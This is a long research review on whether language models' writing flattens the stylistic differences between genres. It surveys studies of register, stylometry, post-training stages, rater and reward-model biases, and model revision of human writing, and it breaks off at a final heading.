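$$\text{distance}^2 = \bar{k}(H,H) + \bar{k}(M,M) - 2\,\bar{k}(H,M)$$

Here $k$ is the similarity of two texts' feature counts, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the counts are identical. The three terms are the average similarity among human texts, among model texts, and between human and model texts. If models write just like people, all three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero.

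In all five registers, the texts of all seven models were further in style from human texts than two samples of human texts are from each other. Rewording the prompts for conversation barely changed the models' ranking, and adding up to three human examples usually reduced this distance only a little. But the distance grows whether a model's style is shifted, flattened or short of variety, so it doesn't show which of these happened.

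The counts of individual features are more informative. Nearly all the models used more nominalisations and participial clauses than people did in every register, which fits the common shift. Models used other nouns more often than people did in conversation, stories and instructions, but less often in academic writing. Academic writing normally has far more nouns than conversation, so this narrows the difference between the two. The effect may be smaller for nouns as a whole, because this count excludes nominalisations, which the models used more than people did in academic writing.

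Two of Biber's dimensions show a similar pattern. All the models wrote conversations that were less involved than people's, and all except Apertus wrote academic introductions that were more narrative than people's. Both differences put the models further from the register's usual extreme. Flattening would also make the models' stories less narrative than people's, but this was true of only some models. The others wrote stories that were as narrative as people's or more so.

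Genres move closer together on some features, but none of these studies found this for every feature. The ChatGPT results also show how much the wording of a request can matter.

### Variety within a genre

Nieth and colleagues also measured how much the texts within each register varied. They divided each feature by its human standard deviation and added up the variances of all 67 features, so the total for people is about 67. Models generally varied less than people in four registers, with exceptions in academic writing, where Apertus and the smaller Llama model were within the human range.

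In conversation, however, the models varied more than people. This may be because the unit of measurement is each feature's standard deviation among people. If people rarely use a feature when they talk, that unit is tiny, so even occasional use by a model adds a lot to the total. All seven models overused constructions such as "the man to whom I spoke", which are rare in everyday speech. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from bookish grammar in some of the conversations, which people might not hear as a natural range of voices.

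ChatGPT-3.5 gave mixed results too. With the role wording, the middle half of its essays covered a range about 24% narrower than the students' on the main dimension, but about 27% wider on the second. Dentella and colleagues describe the overall variation as comparable, which they find surprising because many people wrote the human texts and one model wrote the others.

*More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models within a single genre, news writing. Models wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* stories, given the headline and the first three words. The researchers parsed the results with a detailed computer grammar of English and measured how evenly each source used the available constructions. People used a more varied mix of sentence structures than any of the models. Base models from 2023 used a more varied mix of word types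 than people did, but newer instruction-tuned models used a less varied mix.

The newer models' sentences had a narrower range of lengths. About a third of the journalists' sentences had 15 words or fewer, compared with 35% to 39% of the older base models' sentences and 1% to 4% of the newer models'. Sentence fragments fell from at least 10% of the older models' output to 2% of the newer models'. The newer models also tended to leave out specifics such as names, dates and measurements, and GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone.

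Tuning isn't the only possible cause, because the underlying models and the prompt also differed. The newer models were prompted to act as a professional journalist and write a paragraph of two or three sentences, which could have led them to avoid fragments. The study also covers only news, so it can't show whether the newer models' news had become more like their other writing.

*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes a similar narrowing in phrasing. The same three consecutive words were followed by a wider variety of fourth words in the human texts than in the model texts. The paper connects the models' lack of variety to low information density, which it measures by how predictable the next word is. Density in this sense differs from the noun-heavy density that other researchers describe, because a text can be full of abstract nouns and still be easy to predict.

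### Does every model write the same way?

The studies of grammar found shared tendencies, but not a single AI style. According to Milička and colleagues, the current consensus is that no such style exists, and their own results fit that view. Most models differed from people in similar ways, but to different degrees, and models from the same company were often less similar to each other than to a competitor's models. Among the open models tested by Nieth and colleagues, however, those from the same family tended to resemble one another, even when they differed greatly in size.

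Other researchers have found individual styles in models' vocabulary. For Scientific American's *Each AI Chatbot Has Its Own Distinctive Writing Style*, the linguist Karolina Rudnicka compared hundreds of short texts about diabetes by ChatGPT and Gemini. She used Burrows's Delta, which attributes texts to authors by how often they use common words. A sample of ChatGPT's texts was at a distance of 0.92 from the rest of ChatGPT's writing and 1.49 from Gemini's. A sample of Gemini's texts was 0.84 from the rest of Gemini's writing and 1.45 from ChatGPT's. Gemini wrote "high blood sugar" 158 times and ChatGPT 25 times, while ChatGPT tended to use "blood glucose levels". The texts had the same topic and length, so the difference came from the models.

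*AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) covers texts from five domains. Its main tests used open models, and an extra test used Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4-mini. A small core of features helped separate model texts from human ones for many models, while a larger set of useful features varied by model. Vocabulary diversity, one of the core features, was the most informative feature for Gemini and the fourth most informative for GPT.

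Some language models can easily tell even the newest models apart. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 companies write short stories, news articles and opinion pieces. They showed each text to a language model and asked which model had written it, without offering a list of candidates. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 20% of those by the other eight companies' models. Some of these eight companies' models may have learned from the market leaders' output. The three best detectors attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, and found the same dry wit in them.

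Distinct styles don't rule out flattening, because two models could each write every genre in one voice and still sound different from each other. The detectors' explanations suggest that some of a model's habits do change with the genre. They described GPT's stories as having clipped dialogue and one-line paragraphs, and its news as full of hedges and warnings about gaps in the evidence. Other habits appeared in more than one genre. GPT wrote aphorisms in both stories and opinion pieces, and Gemini gave invented people the same stock names in both stories and news. But the detectors were looking for what distinguishes one company from another, so we can't tell from their explanations whether models vary their style between genres less than people do.

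Some evidence from fiction points against flattening. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) compares human and AI-generated fiction in several genres, including mysteries, science fiction and prize-nominated novels. The AI texts were most similar to human texts of their own genre, and within each genre they varied more than the human texts did. This does not necessarily contradict the findings about grammar and phrasing, because the study uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that mostly represent what a text is about. If a model puts detectives in its mysteries and spaceships in its science fiction, the two genres will differ on this measure even if the sentences are written in the same style. Embedding comparisons are also affected by text length, as the title of *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) says,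 so differences in length could account for some of the result.

### How well do the results apply to current models?

The models in the four main studies are old. Dentella and colleagues collected their texts from ChatGPT-3.5 in November 2023. Reinhart and colleagues tested models released in 2024. The newest models in the 16-model study date from the first half of 2025. Nieth and colleagues published their study in 2026, but they tested open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 generations. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable study of register in the leading models of 2026.

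Newer and larger models weren't consistently closer to people in these studies, so they may not have solved the problem. The common shift also seems to have continued. Desai and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which leading models from different companies share a dense style that people find harder to read. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) tested how well models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus could imitate 100 reviewers. On a map of writing style, most models' reviews were largely separate from the reviewers' own. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, with much more overlap.

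Those results concern imitation within a single genre. A model that can't convincingly imitate a particular reviewer may still write reviews and eulogies in suitably different styles. To test this in current models, researchers would need to give them ordinary requests in several genres, word each request in more than one way, and compare how much style varies between genres in the models' writing and in people's.

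## How much of the flattening do reward models cause?

Nobody seems to have measured how much genre flattening reward models cause. Researchers have measured a related loss of variety, in which tuned models give less varied answers to the same prompt than base models do. In the most detailed study, preference training accounted for about 6% of this loss in one line of models and 35% in another, while training on example answers accounted for most of it in both. This suggests reward models are one cause among several, and often not the largest. But a model can give nearly the same answer each time it gets a particular prompt and still write notices and condolence letters very differently, so these percentages don't apply directly to genres.

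### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | What we should see if it matters |
|---|---|
| The text that base models learn from | Base models already vary less between genres than people do |
| Example answers in one house style | Genres move closer together before preference training starts |
| Raters' preferences, passed on by the reward model | Raters like the same features in every genre, and policies trained on their choices use those features more |
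| Strong optimisation | Genres move closer together as training takes the policy further from its starting point |
| Default system prompts | Changing or removing the prompt restores the differences |
| Requests that don't state a purpose | Stating the purpose restores the differences |

The training text is probably a minor cause. Base models wrote more like people than tuned models did in the studies of register, and they also write more varied stories. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of many sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time". They used another model to label eight attributes of each story, including location, genre and main character, and measured how widely the labels varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger instruction-tuned models wrote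 less varied ones. If the training text were to blame, we would expect larger base models to write less varied stories too, since they learn that text better.

Still, some narrowness is present before tuning. In Gude and colleagues' study of news writing, even the base models used less varied sentence structures than journalists did.

### Which stage of training reduces variety?

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of training stages. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, first on example summaries and then with a reward model built from human comparisons. After each stage, they sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Training with the reward model greatly reduced the variety among summaries of the same post, in both wording and meaning. It also slightly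 reduced the variety across summaries of different posts. This second effect is closer to flattening, because it means the output depends less on the input.

Besides training a policy with the reward model, Kirk and colleagues used it to pick the best of 16 summaries by the model that had learned only from examples. Across different posts, the winning summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as that model's ordinary output. So the reward model's scores alone don't explain the loss of variety across posts. However, picking the best of 16 can make a response at most 16 times as likely, and training has no such limit. All the inputs were Reddit posts, so the experiment didn't compare genres.

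Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a copy from every stage. They compared three lines that began with the same base model:

- **Think** learned from 2.3 million worked examples by two other language models, then went through preference training and reinforcement learning.
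- **Instruct** started from the copy of Think that had learned only from examples. It learned from another 2.2 million examples, which came from a wider range of sources, and then went through the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** skipped the examples and the preference training and went straight to reinforcement learning.

The researchers generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

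| Line | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Preference training accounted for 4 of the 62 points of variety that Think lost and 23 of the 66 that Instruct lost. Karouzos and colleagues think it removed less from Think because training on example answers had already left little to remove.

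This could explain why earlier studies attributed the flattening to different stages of training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites research by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* reports that the effects of the two kinds of training depend on whether we measure the variety of a model's next-word predictions or of its finished responses.

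We also can't use the table to determine how much of the flattening each training stage causes. Preference training may look harmless in Think only because it came second. If it had come first, it might have removed much of the same variety.

There are three other reasons not to treat 6% and 35% as estimates of what reward models do to genre. First, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety in meaning, and variety in wording sometimes moved in the opposite direction. On story prompts, Think's score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its score for wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. Second, Olmo's preference stage used direct preference optimisation, which has no separate reward model. Third, some of Instruct's example answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had already put through preference training. If a reward model gave those models a house style, Olmo could have inherited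 it through the examples, and the effect would appear in the wrong column of the table.

Losing variety isn't always bad. On one programming test, less than 10% of the lost variety was among correct answers, and the rest came from making fewer mistakes. On a test of following precise instructions, though, 83% of the lost variety was among correct answers. In creative writing, a model judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories won only about half of the comparisons.

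### Example answers in a house style

Springer and colleagues also trained models only on example answers, without a reward model. The better a model fitted the examples, the less varied its stories became, and adding more examples reduced the variety further.

To test the cause, they then trained models to write a short description of a text's content before writing the text, without letting the example answers directly change how the models chose these descriptions. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between the tuned and base models. So ordinary training on examples seems to reduce variety largely by changing what a model chooses to write about.

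Training a model on example answers doesn't have to make its writing less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that such training can increase a model's variety when it is too low, or reduce it when it is too high, bringing it closer to that of the target data. The effect depends on the model and the examples, so a developer whose examples included good eulogies, recall notices and lab reports might preserve the differences between those genres.

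Developers have a reason to prefer uniform examples, though. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, trained Llama 3 8B separately on three sets of answers to the same general questions. People wrote the first set, GPT-3.5 reworded those answers for the second, and GPT-3.5 wrote the third from scratch. GPT-4 rated the three sets about equally helpful, but the two GPT-3.5 sets were more consistent in style. In comparisons with GPT-4's answers, the model trained on human answers won 1.9% of the time, the one trained on reworded answers 3.6%, and the one trained on GPT-3.5's own answers 5.7%.

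A language model judged these contests, so the results may simply reflect a bias toward chatbot prose. Answers by a weaker chatbot got lower marks for helpfulness and correctness, yet the model trained on them won 6.2% of the time. But such a bias can't explain the programming results, because the researchers ran the code. Training on human answers gave 26.6% correct programs, compared with 29.8% for reworded answers and 31.0% for GPT-3.5's own answers. A consistent style may make the examples easier to learn from.

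Li and colleagues then built a tool that selects examples in a consistent style. It calculates part of its score from the response alone, using features such as sentence structure, punctuation and headings. A heading therefore affects that part of the score in the same way in a lab report and in a condolence letter. So purpose-blind scoring could flatten genres before preference training begins, by filtering the example answers.

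*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno on a stock story pattern known as "Elias/lighthouse". They traced it to 3,053 stories that one open model's developers used in post-training.

### Do raters prefer the words that models overuse?

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of language models' overuse of words such as "delve" and "underscore". They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts. The tuned version used the adjective "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base version, and the verb "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the base version, and 813 of those more often than the human authors did.

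The two versions differ in more than preference training, so Juzek and Ward tested raters directly. They made 30 pairs of abstracts, matched for length and topic. One abstract in each pair had many of the words that the tuned model favoured, and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers AI companies often hire. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Raters preferred the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

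The evidence for this preference is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair got about 135 ratings. Their second analysis accounts for this, but it tests whether the share differs from zero when it should test whether it differs from 50%. The published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be from 49% to 56%.

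If the preference is real, it could matter even though it is small. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 52.4% win rate means a reward lead of about 0.10 points. With a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, ideal training would multiply the odds of the favoured style by about 7.

But raters' preferences can't easily explain "nuanced", which rose more than any other word. When the abstract with more favoured words included "nuanced", raters preferred it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% otherwise. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word stood out and put people off. People may have turned against it after hearing that chatbots overuse it, in which case today's raters are a poor guide to what the people who rated text for Llama preferred.

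The experiment also covered only scientific abstracts. A preference for a word such as "underscore" could flatten genres only if raters also liked the word in other genres, such as condolence letters, or if the reward model mistakenly generalised the preference to them.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame raters' broader preference for familiar text, which they call *typicality bias*. They support this argument with research in cognitive psychology and report finding the bias in preference datasets. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, raters tend to pick the response that a base model would be more likely to write, even when both responses are equally correct. A reward model that predicted raters perfectly would reproduce the bias, and more data wouldn't remove it.

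This is a plausible reason for models to lose variety within a genre. It doesn't necessarily flatten genres, because a familiar condolence letter looks nothing like a familiar lab report. To see this, suppose that responses are otherwise equally good and that the bias adds $\alpha$ times the log of a response's starting probability to its score. The ideal policy is then

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)^{1 + \alpha/\beta}$$

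Common responses become more common and rare ones become rarer. The model from the earlier example writes 20% of its friendly notes and 90% of its handouts in a neutral style. If we treat each style as a single response and $\alpha = \beta$, training squares the odds of the neutral style. Its share falls to 6% for notes and rises to 99% for handouts. The notes become more like one another, but the gap between the genres widens from 70 percentage points to 93.

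Typicality bias can flatten two genres when the same style is already the most common in both. If the model started with a neutral style in 60% of its notes and 90% of its handouts, a bias of $\alpha = 3\beta$ would raise these shares to 84% and almost 100%, shrinking the gap from 30 points to 16. Example answers in one house style could make that style the most common in every genre, and preference training would then strengthen it.

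Using language models as raters probably wouldn't avoid the problem. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that model judges prefer text they can easily predict, whoever wrote it. It finds that training after the base stage makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes what it prefers as a judge. So this preference may come mostly from the base model.

### From a biased reward model to a policy

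Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced a bias from the preference data to the reward model and then to the policy. They removed responses with lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. When two responses were identical except that one had a list, the reward model scored the version with the list higher 51% of the time, which is almost neutral. Adding a small set of comparisons, equal to 0.7% of the data, in which the response with a list was always marked as better raised this to 77.5%. The same amount of data favouring bold text raised the figure for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

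Next, they trained copies of Llama 3 8B on the same prompts with four reward models: the baseline, one biased toward lists, one toward bold, and one toward both. The reward model biased toward bold produced the larger increase in bold text, and the one with both biases increased both formats more than the baseline did. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias can change a policy's style, because only the reward model differed.

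Even the baseline reward model made the policy use more lists and bold text. Perhaps it gave higher scores to something else that often accompanies them, such as longer or more detailed answers. Training can therefore change how often the policy uses a feature even after that feature is removed from the preference data.

The experiment still doesn't tell us whether genres moved closer together, because Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measured formatting across all responses combined.

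How developers optimise the policy also affects the flattening. With the same number of reward-model scores, methods that kept scoring new responses during training increased formatting more than a method that scored one batch at the start. But stronger optimisation doesn't always reduce variety. When Kirk and colleagues increased the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the summaries became less varied, although the penalty should have preserved variety. Olmo's reinforcement learning had no such penalty, and RL-Zero still kept 93% of the base model's variety.

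What the reward measures seems to matter at least as much. RL-Zero models rewarded for following instructions about format kept 99% of the base model's variety, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%. These rewards came from automatic checks, so a reward model that scores some styles much higher than others could have a larger effect.

### System prompts and unstated purposes

Some flattening may come from how people use models. A chatbot usually receives a system prompt from its developer before the user's request, and a template adds markers to show who is speaking. Karouzos and colleagues cite *The Price of Format* (2025) as evidence that these templates reduce variety. There is less evidence on how system prompts affect genre, but Milička and colleagues found that ChatGPT's long system prompt shifted GPT-3.5's style fairly evenly across genres.

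Changing the prompt recovers only part of the lost variety. Springer and colleagues asked tuned models to brainstorm before writing or to write several different stories at once. Writing several at once helped more, but the stories were still less varied than the base models'. Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked the model for a range of possible responses with their probabilities, and they present this as a way to avoid the loss without retraining. If prompts like these work, the model must still be able to produce the missing responses.

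Unstated purposes could matter more for genre. In the ChatGPT-3.5 study, rewording the request was enough to make essays differ from encyclopedia entries on the main dimension of style. But both versions of the request named the genre, so users may need to do more than name the kind of text they want.

Gude and colleagues found less variety in newer models even though their prompt specified the situation, so a missing purpose can't explain the loss. Changes in journalism can't explain it either, because news writing hardly changed between the two periods.

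But the newer models also differed from the base models in age, training data and prompt, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of tuning. This is true even of the closest match, two versions of Mistral 7B, where the share of sentences with 15 words or fewer fell from 38% to 4%.

The researchers suspect that GPT-4o rarely quotes anyone because its developers trained it not to make things up. If so, a reward could make news less distinctive without favouring any style. A model could avoid a sensible penalty for invented facts by leaving out quotations, which help make a news story read like news.

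### Style as one goal among many

Reward models could also contribute to flattening by failing to protect good style. In Interconnects' *Why AI writing is mid*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, argues that style loses out because developers have many other goals. Preference training has to balance helpfulness, clarity, honesty and more, and style is harder to measure than most of these. Developers also aim for an average user, which suppresses quirks that some readers love and others dislike. Good prose can take longer to read, and companies often pay raters by the item, so raters have a reason to favour answers they can judge quickly.

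If Lambert is right, making a reward model sensitive to purpose won't help much unless developers also give style more weight. A eulogy with the right tone could still score lower than one that lists more of the dead man's achievements. Lambert adds that there is little money in better writing, so developers won't sacrifice performance in mathematics or coding for it.

This is a practitioner's judgement, and Lambert doesn't measure how much each goal contributes. Lambert also says that the familiar chatbot style comes almost entirely from training after the base stage. That fits the evidence from base models, but it doesn't show whether the example answers or the preferences cause the style.

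### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could answer the question by training the same policy twice and changing only whether the reward model's input includes the purpose. They would start with a model already trained on example answers, and write prompts that state a purpose, such as "write to the neighbours about the road closure so that they move their cars". Raters would see the full prompt and compare pairs of responses. The researchers would then train two reward models on the same comparisons, one using the full prompt and the other using only "write about the road closure".

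The researchers would then use each reward model to train a separate copy of the policy. Both policies would have to receive the full prompt, because missing information about what to write would itself flatten a policy's writing. Finally, the researchers would give both policies new requests in several genres and compare the differences between genres in their outputs with those in human writing.

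The ratio $F$ from the previous section, which is 1 when there is no flattening, would show the result. Here is an invented set of results for one pair of genres:

| Model | $F$ | Drop from the model it started from |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.90 | – |
| After example answers | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| After training with the purpose shown | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| After training with the purpose hidden | 0.40 | 0.20 |

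The final policy trained with the purpose hidden falls 0.60 short of people. The base model accounts for 0.10 of this gap, and the example answers added 0.30. Preference training would have added 0.05 even with the purpose shown, and hiding the purpose added another 0.15. In this case, hiding the purpose from the reward model would account for a quarter of the flattening. If the policies trained with the purpose shown and hidden came out the same, either hiding it did no harm or the reward model didn't use it even when it was shown. Testing the two reward models on responses to prompts with different purposes would distinguish these explanations.

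To make the comparison fair, the researchers should compare the policies when they have drifted equally far from the starting model, since one reward model might move its policy further than the other. They should also repeat the training several times, because results vary between runs. They could give a third reward model a purpose taken at random from another prompt, to check that any benefit comes from the right purpose and not just from a longer input. They could also repeat the experiment with a starting model trained on more varied example answers, to see whether uniform examples hide the effect of preference training, as they may have done in Olmo's Think models.

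None of the studies of training stages or rater preferences ran this experiment. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues came closest, by changing the reward model and keeping the starting policy the same. But they varied how much the reward model rewarded lists and bold text, not how much information it had about purpose, and they didn't compare genres.

Existing preference data may not be enough to run it. *BA-DPO* (2026), a paper on removing raters' shared biases, notes that few public preference datasets even identify which rater made each choice. Researchers would probably have to collect a new dataset that also records the purpose each rater had in mind.

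## What happens to people's own writing when a model revises it?

When a model revises people's writing, texts in the same genre usually become more alike, and opinion essays become less personal. We don't know whether different genres also become more alike, because researchers have measured variety within genres but not differences between them.

Revision is a strong test of whether a model fits its writing to a purpose, because the draft can show what the text is for. Unlike a request for "something about the road closure", the resident's note about Mill Lane has a greeting, contractions and an offer of space on the drive, which mark it as a message to neighbours. If the model makes the note sound like a council notice, we can't blame a missing purpose, although a request to "improve" the note might suggest that the user wants something more formal.

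### Variety within each kind of text

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, analysed more than 880,000 texts from seven collections. They had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B rewrite thousands of these texts, using neutral requests such as "Rephrase the following text". They gave each text a complexity score, the average of five measures of vocabulary and sentence structure, and compared how widely the scores varied before and after rewriting.

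The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Its headline result is that rewriting cut this variance by 21–50%, a figure that Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) repeats. That range fits most of the significant results for Reddit stories and scientific abstracts, but the results for other kinds of text are more mixed. The table shows the change in variance after a request to rephrase, and italics mark changes that were not statistically significant.

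| Kind of text | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches in the US Congress | −45% | −58% | −30% |
| Reddit stories | −31% | *−16%* | −50% |
| Scientific abstracts | −22% | −21% | −29% |
| Facebook posts | −35% | −20% | *−12%* |
| Reactions to news articles | *−35%* | *−10%* | *−22%* |
| Stream-of-consciousness essays | *+1%* | −26% | *+6%* |

The speeches lost the most variety, but they date from the 1870s to the 2010s, so a rewrite in modern English would remove differences between periods as well as between speakers. Length could also explain some of the results. Two of the five measures, the share of distinct words and the number of words used only once, depend on text length. If the models returned texts of more similar length, their variance could fall for that reason alone.

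Every comparison in the table is within one kind of text. Sourati and colleagues did not test whether stories, abstracts and speeches became more like one another, and a fall in variance can't tell us. To see why, suppose that rewriting moves each text's score $x$ a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward a target $T_g$ for its genre $g$:

$$x' = (1 - \lambda)\,x + \lambda\, T_g$$

The variance within the genre falls to $(1-\lambda)^2$ of its original value, wherever the target is. A fall of 21–50% therefore means that $\lambda$ is between about 11% and 29%. The gap between the averages of genres A and B becomes

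$$\text{gap}' = (1-\lambda)\,\text{gap} + \lambda\,(T_A - T_B)$$

If both genres have the same target, the gap between them also shrinks by 11–29%, which would be flattening. If each genre's target is its own average, the gap stays the same. If the targets are further apart than the genres were, the gap grows.

Some of the other results confirm that a fall in variance is weak evidence of which style a model is moving text toward. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to make Reddit stories more academic, the variance fell by 18%. When they asked for clear and straightforward language, it fell by 27%. The two requests should produce quite different styles, yet both made the stories more alike. A better test of flattening would compare the average score of each kind of text before and after rewriting, and the researchers already have the texts they need for this.

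*Voice Under Revision* (2026), which studies personal narratives revised by GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude, comes a little closer to comparing kinds of text. When the models were asked simply to improve the text, the number of commas rose by 67%, from about 8 to 13 per text. Twelve of the study's 13 features moved in consistent directions across written recollections, oral-history transcripts and Reddit posts, but all three could have shifted in the same way without becoming more alike. GPT-5.4 and Gemini merged sentences, leaving four or five fewer per text, while Claude split them and added nine.

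### How models revise an opinion piece

The most detailed comparison with human revision uses essays by 86 university students. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, each student drafted an essay for or against self-driving cars, suitable as an opinion piece in a local newspaper. An expert commented on the draft, and the student revised it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, and compared each model's revision with the student's own.

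The students typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. They also used more nouns, and GPT-5 mini's revisions contained 27% more than the drafts.

Fewer pronouns and more nouns would move a text toward the informational end of Biber's first dimension. That suits an encyclopedia entry better than an opinion piece, where readers expect the writer to speak from experience. The draft and an expert's comments both indicated what the text was for, so it looks more like the models gave too little weight to its purpose than like they lacked information about it. But the experiment covers only one genre, so the models may make the same change in every genre.

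Abdulhai and colleagues report nearly as large an effect with a prompt they call "minimal". Pronouns fell by 31–56% and adjectives rose by 40–87%. The prompt told the model to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count. It didn't ask for as few changes as possible, so these figures don't show that models make large changes even when asked for a light edit.

The request to revise the essay for grammar is a better test. The researchers measured how far each revision moved an essay's embedding, which mostly represents its content. Without the expert's comments, the grammar request moved essays by 0.04 with Gemini and 0.05 with GPT-5 mini. The "minimal" request moved them by 0.35 and 0.24. So these models could edit lightly when the request was narrow. Measured with a second embedding, adding the expert's comments to the grammar request roughly tripled the movement. The comments dealt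 with claims and evidence as well as wording, which may explain the increase.

Even a light edit can damage an argument. One student wrote that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. After Claude edited the grammar, the essay said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which no longer supported its conclusion that America was not ready.

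Embeddings can miss errors like this because the original and the rewrite are about the same thing. We should therefore be careful with the finding by Sourati and colleagues that rewriting largely preserves meaning. In their study, 87% of the similarity scores between originals and rewrites were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts by hand and rated almost all of them very similar. This is good evidence that the models kept to the subject and the main events, but weaker evidence that they would preserve a writer's position in an argument.

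### From model edits to published writing

People can reject a model's edits, so what they publish may differ from what the model produces. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, studied both in language technology research. They collected prompts that colleagues and students used to improve their own writing, such as "Please polish the following text", and then had GPT-3.5 edit 3,000 passages from papers published in 2022. They also compared about 20,000 published papers from 2020–2022 with about 17,500 from mid-2023 to the end of 2024.

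In the published papers, "utilize", "comprehensive" and "subsequently" became more common, while "use", "good" and "then" became less common. The edited passages had longer words and a less varied vocabulary than the originals. Miletić and Falk attribute the changes in published papers to language models because they resemble the changes in the edited passages. But some authors may have picked up the new words from reading model-edited papers, without using a model themselves.

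Sourati and colleagues also tracked published writing from 2018 onward. The complexity of computer science abstracts was already becoming less varied before ChatGPT's release, and the monthly decline in variance almost tripled afterward. In Reddit stories, the variance began a clear decline only after the release. In local news, it dropped as soon as ChatGPT appeared. That drop is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because few reporters could have adopted it yet, and the estimated amount of AI writing did not predict later changes in the news.

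Student writing can become more like a model's without losing what distinguishes its genre. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,619 data analysis reports from one introductory course at Carnegie Mellon University between 2021 and 2025. The reports became more like academic text written by models, especially in the first and last fifths, which roughly correspond to the introduction and conclusion. But they also became more like articles by expert statisticians. Moving closer to experts' style for a genre could make a report more distinct from a personal essay.

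The comparison covers whole classes, so we can't tell from it how much of the change came from students who used models. Students may also have learned to hide their use by removing words that would give it away. Colando and colleagues cite research by Mak and Walasek on psychology reports, in which eight words associated with ChatGPT became much more common between 2023 and 2024 and then declined in 2025.

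*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports an older experiment in which 38 experienced writers produced 300 short essays. They wrote some alone, some with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and some with suggestions from InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback. The experiment recorded every keystroke to separate the writers' words from the model's. Each model contributed about a third of the text in the essays written with it.

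On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between the main points of essays on the same topic was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the increase with InstructGPT was statistically significant. It came mainly from the text the model contributed, since the text people typed themselves was unaffected. This fits the evidence that tuning reduces variety, but the experiment can't separate the effects of training on example answers and preference training.

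Some people let the model do all the writing. Abdulhai and colleagues compared about 9,000 pairs of reviews submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. Both reviews in each pair assessed the same paper, but detection software had classified one as human and the other as model-written. The model-written reviews gave slightly higher scores on average (4.43 against 4.13). They were also more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, while the human reviews more often discussed whether the paper was clear. So in this case the change affected the standards by which reviewers judged the papers, as well as the style of the reviews.

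### Is a common style a loss?

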